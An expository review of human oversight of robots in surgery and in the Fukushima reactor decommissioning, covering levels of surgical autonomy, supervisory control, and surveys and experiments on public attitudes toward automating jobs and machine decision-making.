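# Human oversight of AI and robots in surgery and other dangerous work, and public attitudes toward it

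## What human oversight means when machines do dangerous or delicate work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Robots work under such oversight in places that would injure a human worker, such as a wrecked nuclear reactor, and in operating theatres, where a small mistake can injure a patient. One case of each kind shows how much the two settings share and how they differ.

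On 2 October 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began feeding a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor at Fukushima, which melted down after the March 2011 tsunami. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm will cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets and collect images and 3D data, which should take about half a year. TEPCO hopes to remove several grams of fuel debris next year. Its two earlier attempts, in November 2024 and April 2025 (METI, *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, 2025), yielded about 0.9 grams in total. Around 880 tonnes remain in the plant, according to AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). The arm is 22 metres long, has 18 axes and weighs 4.6 tons, according to its developer, IRID (2026). TEPCO (2026) states that the arm's operators work from a remote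 operations center. They work remotely because of the radiation. Even on the fifth floor of the reactor building, beside the spent fuel pool, readings are as high as 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour, too much for workers to stay long, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026).

AquaBeam, a robot for prostate surgery, also cuts with a water jet. According to Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a camera view and ultrasound images go into a treatment map for each patient, and the robot removes the tissue once the map is complete.

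The tools are similar, but they endanger different people. At Fukushima, the robot keeps workers away from radiation, and if its arm cuts the wrong thing, the most likely loss is equipment or time. A prostate robot isn't used to protect the surgeon, and its jet puts the patient at risk, who can do nothing about it. Stopping the machine also has different consequences. A halted arm in a reactor can often wait while engineers work out what went wrong, but halting an operation leaves the patient with a procedure half done.

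The distinction is somewhat blurred. A serious accident at a nuclear site would affect people far from the control room, and TEPCO is removing the 28 unused fuel assemblies from the No. 2 pool before the 587 spent ones because, Jiji Press reports, the unused fuel poses less risk if something goes wrong. Still, who the machine protects is a separate question from who its mistakes would hurt, and a supervisor may be there for either reason.

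Robots for surgery and for dangerous work share a root in remote manipulators. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) recounts how Raymond Goertz built these in the 1940s and 1950s so that people could handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. Interest spread to medicine in the 1980s and 1990s, while nuclear power activity was declining. In both fields a barrier separates the operator from the task, whether radiation in Goertz's laboratory or the small incision in keyhole surgery. Much of the vocabulary of oversight therefore applies to both.

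### Kinds of oversight

Several of the terms use the word "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and then senses the result. Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" broadly, for any system in which people give feedback, check output, make decisions or label data, and they trace the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. A narrower sense is more useful for robots. A human is *in the loop* when a given step cannot happen unless a person performs or approves it. For example, a robot that mills bone for a joint implant removes bone only after the surgeon has validated a plan and registered the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the actual position of the patient's bone (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026, in *Surgery 4.0*).

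Once the milling starts, the same surgeon is *on the loop*: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. With the TSolution One, a robot of this type, the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody watches or approves. Gumbs and colleagues point to the pacemaker and the implanted defibrillator, which sense, decide and act on the heart for years with no clinician involved. (Research on automation also uses "out of the loop" for a supervisor who is present but has lost track of what the machine is doing. That is a fault in a supervisor's awareness, and it can befall someone whose official place is in or on the loop.)

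The terms *teleoperation* and *shared control* describe how a person and a machine divide up the movement itself. In teleoperation, the machine reproduces a person's movements, from the same room or from far away. In 2001, a surgeon in New York used it to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, working by sight alone because the system transmitted no sense of touch. In shared control, the person's and the machine's commands act on the same movement at the same time. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of a proposed use in surgery on a beating heart, where the robot would sense the heart's motion and add it to the surgeon's, so that the instrument moves with the heart and the surgeon can work as though it were still.

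Under *supervised autonomy*, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person who has approved the plan watches and can intervene. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) describes a surgeon who indicates where a running suture should go and then monitors the robot as it sews. The surgeon is in the loop for choosing the suture line and on the loop for the stitching, whereas a teleoperating surgeon is in the loop for every movement.

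### The supervisor's five tasks

Supervising a robot differs from steering it. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea of *supervisory control* in 1967, when engineers were struggling with the effects of delay on remote manipulators. If a signal takes seconds or minutes to arrive, an operator who steers the robot relies on an outdated picture. The operator can avoid this problem by sending goals instead of movements. Controllers of the Mars rovers, for example, set the goal of a movement, and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it.

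Supervisory control was modelled on the supervisor of human staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to subordinates and gets back a summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a more exact definition. In the strict sense, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by measuring the effects of its actions and correcting them. The paper's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

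They divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, and the Fukushima arm makes a fair illustration of all five.

- Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. TEPCO (2026) moves the arm by movement programs that it verifies in advance, to ensure that the path is clear of structures.
- Instructing means giving the plan to the computer. An operator runs the arm's program with a mouse, checking joint angles and speed along the way.
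- Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. The operators have camera footage and a virtual space, built from 3D data, that displays the arm's position relative to its surroundings.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency. An operator who saw a cable where the virtual model had empty space would have to do this.
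- Learning means drawing on experience to plan better. TEPCO will use the images and 3D data from this investigation to design new equipment.

These tasks run at different speeds. The supervisor monitors and adjusts in a quick inner cycle, intervenes and gives new instructions in a slower one, and may apply what they learn to planning only after a long interval. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's activity as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". They say a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might be unable to weigh all the information even if it were available. They add that control computers do badly in nonroutine situations, because designers cannot write the right equations for them in advance. So the human tends to be needed most when the system is hardest to understand. Their judgment about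 computers dates from 1984, but human attention is still as limited as it was then.

### Levels of autonomy for surgical robots

In an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for how much of the work of surgery a machine does, based on the levels for self-driving cars. It runs from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). Later authors describe who does what at each level using four functions from an international technical report on medical equipment. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists these as generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. The first two make up planning. The table below follows Yang's levels, with Lee and colleagues' division of roles for levels 1 to 5.

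| Level | Who plans | Who moves the instrument | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon; a robot, if there is one, only reproduces the surgeon's motion | Surgeon |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, continuously, while the robot steadies, guides or limits the motion | Surgeon, with aids from the robot |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Robot, for a specific task that the surgeon starts | Robot checks its own actions; surgeon monitors and intervenes |
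| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans; surgeon selects, revises or approves one | Robot | Robot, with less close oversight from the surgeon |
| 4, high autonomy | Robot makes and selects the plan; surgeon approves it | Robot | Robot, under a surgeon who can step in at any time or when the robot requests it |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot; a surgeon may watch, but the robot does not need one |

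The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for oversight, because the surgeon's control changes from continuous to a series of separate decisions. An example of level 1 is the virtual fixture, software that guides or limits the movement of the surgeon's hand, much as a ruler does for a pencil. At level 4, Yang and colleagues imagine a robotic trainee that operates under a senior surgeon. If a robot at this level meets something it cannot handle safely, it may pass control to the surgeon mid-task, which is known as a *takeover*. Yang and colleagues considered level 5 science fiction in 2017, and the 2026 review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* reports that no system has reached it. Of 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lee and colleagues found 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

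A surgical robot's level of autonomy depends partly on who assigns it. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1 and reserve 0 for surgery without a robot. Lee and colleagues put bone-milling robots at level 3 because the robot proposes a plan and the surgeon approves it. Gumbs and colleagues put the same kind of milling at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, cuts the tissue. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The names of the levels also vary. Nagy and Haidegger call level 3 "supervised autonomy", a phrase that in its wider sense also fits the suturing robot at level 2.

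The column on watching may be misleading too. A level 3 robot is supposed to monitor the operation and update its plan, but in practice the surgeon still watches the cutter. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes current knee robots as machines that mostly follow preplanned paths under continuous supervision, with little ability to perceive changes during the operation.

A single level also describes a robot poorly, because levels apply to tasks. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robotic assistants, most of them done on artificial models of the body or in simulation. In one common arrangement, the surgeon teleoperates the main instruments while another arm moves the camera by itself. In one study, the assistant found and suctioned away blood. The cutting in such an operation is at level 0 or 1 and the camera work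 or suction is at level 2, within the same few minutes. Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its highest capability, so their grade is a poor guide to how much the surgeon does by hand during the rest of the procedure. The equipment at Fukushima also mixes automatic and manual control. TEPCO moves the long arm by program, but operators in a remote room manually control the two-armed manipulator that handles the tools.

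A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. A robot that steers a camera by itself may be safer than a level 1 robot that a surgeon is using next to an artery.

### Three separate questions

When people say that a dangerous machine should have "a human in charge", they may be making any of three claims. One is that patients, workers or the public want a supervisor to be there. Surveys and experiments on attitudes can settle only this claim. A patient may feel safer because a surgeon is in the room, whether or not the surgeon could intervene in time.

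Another is whether the design gives the supervisor real control, which takes more than a stop button. Sheridan and Hennessy held that a competent supervisor needs only the information relevant to the decision, in a form that is easy to understand, along with alerts when something needs attention and some indication of what each course of action would lead to. They also warned that a supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may be unable to tell whether the machine is correcting itself using feedback from the real world or carrying out its instructions without it. The 0 to 5 scale only partly addresses this question, because it records which decisions belong to the surgeon but not whether the surgeon has the time and the view to make them well.

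Evidence on whether the supervisor prevents harm has to come from errors and injuries. It should cover how often the machine went wrong, how often the person noticed, whether the correction came in time, and whether some interventions made things worse. Good controls do not guarantee a good result, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight. Their position paper is about software agents and has no data on robots, but this argument applies to robots too.

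According to Lee and colleagues, today's level 2 and level 3 surgical robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. This design makes patients safer only if surgeons recognise bad plans, and a surgeon who approved every plan without reading it would still meet the requirement. Lee and colleagues think the approach may be adequate for the robots now on the market, but doubt that it will be for more autonomous ones.

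## Which jobs people want machines to take

Roboticists often say that machines should take the "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) found the phrase in 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024. Only 25 of the papers defined any of the three words, and only 80 named an actual job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. The phrase rests on the assumption that people don't want these jobs and would be glad to see a machine do them. Much of the apparent support for this assumption in opinion polls depends on how pollsters ask their questions.

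### Polls in the United States and Europe

In a May 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 American adults, 85% favoured limiting machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for humans (Smith and Anderson, 2017, *Automation in Everyday Life*). Large majorities of both parties agreed. The parties were much further apart on a guaranteed income for people in a heavily automated economy, which 77% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supported (counting people who lean towards each party).

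Respondents had to suppose that robots and computers had become capable of doing many human jobs, and then say which policies they would support. One policy would limit machines to dangerous jobs, and another would pay people to do work that machines could do faster or cheaper. The 85% who supported the first policy were therefore supporting a restriction. Someone who likes the idea of robots in mines would support it, and so would someone who wants no robots anywhere but could tolerate them in mines. Someone who wants robots in mines, offices and shops would oppose it, despite liking the idea of robots in dangerous work.

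The figure therefore combines support for limiting automation with approval of robots doing dangerous work, and there is no way to tell from the answers how much each contributed. Support for a limit probably contributed a lot. When Pew asked about a future in which machines can do many human jobs, 72% of respondents were worried, 33% were enthusiastic, and 76% expected economic inequality to become much worse.

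People also may not have held the view firmly. When Pew asked respondents to choose between two statements about the same future, 58% favored limits on the number of jobs businesses can replace with machines, while 41% said businesses are justified in automating if they get better work at lower cost. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least 26% of Americans (85 plus 41, minus 100) wanted to confine machines mainly to dangerous jobs and also thought businesses were justified in automating whatever machines do better and more cheaply, which are hard positions to reconcile. My best guess is that many people agreed with a humane-sounding policy without having a settled view on how far automation should go.

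Driving is also dangerous work, but most of the same respondents wanted a person to stay in the vehicle. Smith and Anderson report that 87% favoured requiring every driverless vehicle to have a human in the driver's seat who could take control in an emergency, including 53% of all respondents who favoured this strongly. That person would be on the loop, as defined earlier. A mining robot mostly endangers itself, whereas a driverless car can endanger its passengers and other road users, so danger alone doesn't make people willing to hand a job to a machine. Americans could not buy a fully autonomous car in 2017, and respondents were judging a machine that few of them had seen.

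European polls have asked more about robots in general. In 2012 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, found support highest for robots in space exploration and manufacturing, and found opposition to robots that care for people. The support for robots in space fits the idea that robots should go where people would get hurt, but the opposition to robot carers does not fit it well. Nakajima and colleagues note that caregivers run a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders from repetitive tasks and long hours of standing.

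Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) draws on interviews with 26,415 people in the 27 EU countries between 25 April and 22 May 2024. Of these, 62% had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace and 32% had a negative one. Positive views were most common in Denmark (86%) and least common in Greece and Portugal (48%). In 2017, when the wording was slightly different, 61% had a positive view.

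The question defined robots as machines that do tasks humans normally do, by themselves or, often, working together with a human. Its two examples were a robot that performs surgery together with a surgeon and an automatic till in a supermarket. Neither has much to do with dangerous work, and the surgical robot already has a surgeon present to supervise it. A question about a robot operating alone might have drawn less favourable answers.

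Two other figures from this survey are weaker evidence of support for human oversight than they seem. The survey found that 84% agreed that robots and AI need careful management, but that statement is so mild that it is easy to agree with. It also found that 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making, but this proposal was in a list of rules for digital technology at work, beside limits on the automated monitoring of employees and more transparency about decisions in human resources. Respondents were probably thinking of software that manages people, not of a robot arm, and 78% were concerned about the use of such software to fire workers automatically.

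The Eurobarometer question closest to dangerous work was about using digital technologies to improve workers' safety and security. About 67% approved, compared with 49% for using them to allocate tasks or manage shifts. But these safety technologies would include devices that don't replace workers, such as gas alarms. The survey asked more directly about dull work, and 66% agreed that AI is necessary because it can do jobs that people see as boring or repetitive. The same share agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs.

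### Testing the rule across hundreds of jobs

None of these polls compared dangerous jobs with safe ones. A better test is to ask about many jobs without mentioning danger, then check whether people favor robots for the dangerous ones. Takayama, Ju and Nass did this in *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull* (2008), using 812 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes jobs and includes expert ratings of their characteristics.

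Takayama and her colleagues recruited 250 volunteers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them five cents each. Every volunteer saw 28 randomly chosen jobs, each with a one-line description, and answered two questions about each job on a seven-point scale from robots to people. One question was who would be most capable of doing the job. The other was whom the volunteer would be most comfortable with if robots and people were equally capable. The researchers then used regression to see which of the experts' ratings predicted the answers. If people want robots to do dangerous work, jobs with more hazards should have drawn answers nearer the robot end.

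Job hazards had no significant effect on whether volunteers preferred a person or a machine for a job, and neither did the physical environment or how routine the work was. Of the characteristics in this group, only the amount of communication mattered, and volunteers preferred people for jobs that involve a lot of it.

In *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?* (2011), Ju and Takayama put the same questions to 134 robotics experts, recruited through professional mailing lists between 2008 and 2010, and compared their answers with those of 258 non-experts. The table lists the features that predicted a preference in each group. The 2008 row combines answers about capability and comfort, and the other two rows use comfort only.

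| Group | Features that favour robots | Features that favour people | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers (Takayama and colleagues) | Memorisation; keen perception; practical, hands-on work; knowledge of the humanities; service to others | Previous experience; artistic work; evaluating information; varied dealings with other people | 6% |
| Non-experts (Ju and Takayama) | Leading projects and making decisions; dependability | None | 3% |
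| Robotics experts (Ju and Takayama) | Guiding subordinates; clear speech; creative thinking; flexible sorting of things into categories; dependability; knowledge of construction | Interpreting information; cramped or awkward workspaces; negotiation; coordinating several limbs; initiative; artistic work | 10% |

Experts were slightly keener on robots overall, averaging 4.09 on the seven-point scale against 3.84 for non-experts. Experts judged what robots *could* do by the sensory abilities a job requires, such as distance vision or telling colours apart. Non-experts doubted that robots could memorise what a job requires or serve customers.

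The oddest expert answer was a preference for people over robots in cramped and awkward workspaces. Sending a robot into a pipe or a collapsed building is close to the textbook case for sparing people dirty and dangerous work. Ju and Takayama attribute the preference to doubts about what robots can do in such places. That may well be right, but the question told respondents to assume equal ability. Neither study found a significant difference between answers about what robots could do and answers about what they should do, so respondents may have been unable to set ability aside.

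Another result seems to contradict the rule directly. Non-experts rated jobs with exposure to hazardous equipment as ones that robots could do but shouldn't. Ju and Takayama suggest that people may want to protect robots from hazards. This reading relies heavily on a gap between two ratings, which would also appear if respondents thought robots especially able to handle dangerous machinery and felt about as comfortable with them there as anywhere else. Some jobs that look clearly dirty and dangerous were among those with the largest gaps in the other direction, rated as jobs that robots should do but couldn't. They included earth drillers, who may use explosives, and people who set up crushing and grinding machines.

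The job features in these studies explain only 3% to 10% of the variation in people's answers. The 2008 study had 250 people rate 28 jobs each, which gave fewer than nine ratings per occupation. Testing as many as 277 job descriptors for significant predictors will also turn up some by chance. Some results were reversed between the studies. In 2008 volunteers favoured robots for jobs that need memorisation, but in the later study non-experts thought people more capable at those jobs. Volunteers in 2008 also favoured robots more when the middle of the scale read "both robots and people" than when it read "either", while the later study found the opposite. Ju and Takayama mention the changed economic climate but say they can't explain the difference.

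The lists of favoured features are therefore best treated as a record of past attitudes. The failure to find an effect of danger is more interesting, but the hazard ratings came from experts, while respondents saw only a job title and a line of description and may not have known which jobs injure people. Official statistics don't make this easy to learn, since Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. So the studies show that danger doesn't dominate people's choices when nobody mentions it, but not that people would ignore it if they knew about it.

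### Objections to poor performance and objections of principle

Friis and Riley (2025) studied similar questions about AI on a much larger scale in *Performance or Principle*. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, about 25 per occupation, from Americans matched to the census by quota. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults each rated a set of jobs twice, once for AI as it is now and once for an AI that does the job better than a human and costs less.

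The two ratings distinguish people who object to a machine because it performs badly from people who think it wrong for a machine to do the job at all. Only the first group should change their minds when the machine performs well. Friis and Riley also measured the second attitude directly, with a scale of moral repugnance.

Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with today's AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. They rejected AI for 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, however good it was. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about AI's performance and will fade as AI improves.

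Their own figures suggest more caution. Out of every 100 occupations, 70 lacked support for automation at first. When the survey described a better and cheaper AI, 28 of these gained support and 42 did not. If 12 of the 42 are off limits on principle, people don't find automation repugnant in the other 30 but still don't accept it, even from a machine that does the job better than humans. Support may have risen in those jobs, but not enough, or respondents may not have believed in the AI that the survey described. Some may have been thinking of the people who hold the jobs now, an objection based on neither performance nor principle in this sense. The scenario also changed performance and price together, so the results can't show which of them changed people's minds.

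These answers are far more permissive than Pew's. Dangerous jobs can hardly make up 58% of a list of 940 occupations. The institute's summary gives cashiers and conveyor operators, neither known mainly for danger, as examples of work where acceptance of automation exceeds what AI can do. Some of the difference from 2017 may be a real change of opinion. But Pew asked about a general policy for a future that worried most respondents, while Friis and Riley asked about one job at a time, and a person can easily want strict limits on machines in general and still accept the automation of file clerks.

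The jobs that people reserve for humans also cast doubt on the 2008 results. In 2008, people leaned towards robots for jobs that involve service to others, and Takayama and her colleagues gave physical therapists as an example of workers who score high on that feature. In the newer survey, the jobs people won't give to machines centre on care, as they did for Europeans in 2012.

### What workers would give up themselves

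The surveys described so far asked people mostly about other people's jobs. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers about their own. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, recruited online through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. The workers rated 844 tasks that they knew from experience. The study covers only work that can be done on a computer, not physical robots, so it provides evidence about dull work but not dangerous work.

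Workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do so completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Shao and colleagues count an average above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of the tasks met that threshold. But 3 on this scale means "moderately" rather than neutral, and only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more.

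When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, they also chose reasons. The most common reason, chosen in 69% of cases, was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. Workers cited repetitiveness in 47% of cases and stress in about a quarter.

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a smaller study of 202 workers and 171 tasks. Workers most wanted to delegate to AI the tasks they saw as pointless. Ghia and colleagues also stress that people value some tasks within a job much more than others, which surveys of whole occupations can't detect.

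Shao and colleagues also found that 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% didn't trust the accuracy or reliability of AI, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% felt it lacked human qualities. An equal partnership between worker and AI was the most common preference in 45% of occupations. However, Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration a task would *need* to be done effectively, so a worker could answer "a great deal" because of a low opinion of AI, without particularly wanting to stay involved.

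Fear of replacement has also shifted toward office workers. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers four countries, reports that 40% of white-collar workers worry about AI replacing them, against 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine manual work. A rule that confines machines to dangerous and unhealthy jobs would now protect the workers who worry most, so office workers have more reason to support it than they did when Pew asked.

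### Injury, good jobs and low regard

People could want machines to do dangerous jobs for at least three reasons. They may want to spare workers injury. They may want to keep the jobs people like for people, which leaves the dangerous ones for machines. Or they may look down on the work and not mind who or what does it. All three reasons lead to the same answer about a robot in a sewer, so a survey can only tell them apart by asking about jobs where they lead to different answers.

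If people want robots to spare workers from injury, they should consider more hazardous jobs more suitable for robots, other things being equal. Neither study of O*NET occupations found this. The opposition to robots in care work also suggests that this wish is easily outweighed, since care workers are often injured. None of this shows that people are indifferent to injuries. The policy in Pew's question, which explicitly mentioned danger, got more agreement than any of Pew's other policies on jobs, but the question offered no other group of jobs for comparison.

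The evidence that people want to keep good jobs for humans is somewhat better. Takayama and colleagues found that volunteers were more likely to prefer people for jobs with good working conditions, such as chief executive, than for jobs with poor ones, such as roofer. This was their only result that came close to supporting the rule about dirty and dangerous work. In the later study, experts and non-experts both seemed to resist robots in comfortable jobs, the experts in those with good working conditions and the non-experts in those that involve a lot of sitting. Friis and Riley report that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more.

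These findings have problems too. A regression line that puts chief executives near the human end also puts roofers near the robot end, so it can't show whether respondents wanted to keep the executive's job for people or spare people the roofer's job. The effect also disappeared when Takayama and her colleagues tested all the job features together. As for pay, well-paid jobs often involve judgement and dealing with people, and respondents may have wanted to keep those jobs for people because of these qualities rather than the salary.

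Low regard for the work is the reason with the least direct evidence. None of these surveys asked respondents both how much they respected a job and whether a machine should do it. In 2008, the recognition that a job offers had no significant effect on preferences, but recognition at work isn't quite the same as public respect for the job. The finding by Ghia and colleagues is about tasks that workers themselves consider pointless, not jobs that outsiders look down on.

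The difference matters because "dirty" is partly a judgement about status. In the social science that Nakajima and colleagues review, dirty work means work with a physical, social or moral taint, which doesn't determine how much people respect it. Surgeons do dirty work in this sense but have high prestige. Funeral directors and butchers both deal with death, but funeral directors have higher standing in the United States. Many people in stigmatised jobs take pride in them, so a survey of the general public can easily overstate how much these workers want to be rid of their work.

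People can have different reasons for wanting machines to take over rubbish collection. American refuse and recycling collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, and the public gives the job a prestige score of 34 out of 100. Collectors often find their routes repetitive, but they like the variety of tasks, their crews and the people they meet. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends trucks with a mechanical arm that picks up the bins, to prevent back injuries and muscle strains. Such a truck needs only a driver, who works the arm with a joystick from the cab. Someone who worries about collectors' injuries would welcome it, and so might someone who thinks little of their job. A collector might want the arm but object to losing the crew.

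## Why people want a human to stay in charge

Most Americans in Pew's 2017 survey wanted every driverless car to carry a person who could take over. Polls can't explain this preference, but experiments can help, because researchers can describe the same decision to different groups and change only who or what makes it.

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people want a human in charge. People may think that a machine lacks the kind of mind needed to make moral decisions, or fear that it will overlook what is unique about them. They may want some control over a tool that makes mistakes, or want someone to answer for the result. All of these reasons could be true at once, but each implies a different role for the supervisor. If machines lack the right kind of mind, a person has to make the decision. If people only want a little control, being able to make small adjustments might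 be enough. If they want accountability, the supervisor may never need to touch the controls.

### Machines without minds

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) proposes that this aversion arises because people think moral decisions need a complete human mind, with both agency (the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions) and experience (the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain). People credit machines with some agency but almost no experience, so the theory predicts that they will object when a machine decides a matter of life and death.

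In one of the studies, participants read about Jason, a child who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. New surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Half the participants read that a Dr Jones decides to operate, and half that a computer system called HealthComp does. Jason dies in both versions. Participants then rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 226 people in the analysis, the average rating was 2.81 for the doctor and 1.91 for the computer. The effect size was 0.79, meaning the gap between the averages was about four-fifths of the typical spread of answers. Bigman and Gray treat 0.5 as a medium effect.

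Bigman and Gray tested whether people prefer the doctor because they expect machines to decide badly. They ran the story again with a happy ending, in which Jason regains control of his body, and analyzed responses from 214 people. The doctor still scored higher (3.43 against 2.71, an effect size of 0.62). The effect was much larger for life-and-death decisions in driving, at 1.60, but that study specified no outcome, so some participants may have rated the computer lower because they expected it to crash.

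HealthComp decides whether to operate but does not perform the surgery. People who object to it might still accept a robot that mills bone according to a plan the surgeon has approved, because a human has already made the decision they care about.

It is harder to establish whether people object because they think the computer lacks a mind. Participants also rated how well the doctor or the computer could think, plan and feel, and Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, a statistical method that tests whether one difference can account for another. In the story where Jason dies, the difference in acceptance between the doctor and the computer was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for perceived mind. In the story where he recovers, perceived agency (the ability to think and plan) helped to account for the difference, but the perceived ability to feel did not.

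These analyses rely on ratings that the same person gives within a few minutes, and the influence could run the other way, with people rating the computer's abilities lower because they dislike its role. A companion study about a drone strike gives a hint of this. Participants rated the decision-maker's capacity to think or feel higher when the strike killed a terrorist than when it killed four children (2.89 against 2.56), although the outcome is little evidence of that capacity.

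In a stronger test, Bigman and Gray varied how much a machine seemed able to feel and measured whether acceptance changed too. They had 240 people hear HealthComp speak either in a flat voice, describing itself as having no emotions, or in an expressive voice, describing itself as able to feel. The expressive voice raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not a significant change. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine is also unnerving, and that this cancelled the benefit. That may be right, but 1.95 is still a low score, so perhaps participants just didn't believe the voice. The results fit the theory better when the decision-maker was human. Participants found it less acceptable for an officer to decide on a drone strike when he was described as having either little capacity to think or little capacity to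 feel.

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer, so 96 gave the doctor the final decision. The last option is roughly what happens when a surgeon reviews a robot's plan. But the choices did not include a computer advised by a doctor, so some people may have picked the advised doctor because they wanted two opinions, without caring much who made the final decision.

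### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Patients may also worry that a machine will overlook what sets them apart from other patients, a concern that Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In real and hypothetical choices, people were less likely to use automated care than human care and would pay less for it. They also gave less weight to differences in how well the providers performed.

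Several of the experiments test uniqueness neglect directly. Longoni and colleagues report that resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and that it disappeared when the care was for somebody else. The second result is more telling, because if people thought machines were generally less accurate than doctors, they should have objected on behalf of other patients too.

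The resistance attributed to uniqueness neglect vanishes when someone else is the patient, so uniqueness neglect can't explain why people objected when a computer decided on surgery for Jason, a stranger to them. A belief that machines lack minds, in turn, can't easily explain why that resistance vanishes. One set of experiments tested which care people would use, and the other tested what they think a machine may decide. A patient facing surgery could well have both concerns.

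Resistance also disappeared when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing supervision. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, physicians who verify and endorse a machine's recommendations will be key to building trust. But describing the automated care as personalised had the same kind of effect with no doctor involved. A prostate robot that cuts according to a map of each patient's anatomy might therefore reassure some patients by its design, independently of the surgeon who watches it.

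*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) offers a rival explanation for resistance to medical AI. People find algorithms hard to understand, and they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide. On this account, a supervising doctor makes a decision feel easier to understand, whether or not the doctor knows anything particular about the patient.

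### Some control, however slight

The best evidence about control comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted high school students' maths scores from nine facts about each student, and were paid according to their accuracy. Scores were percentiles, which rank a student against others on a scale of 100. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

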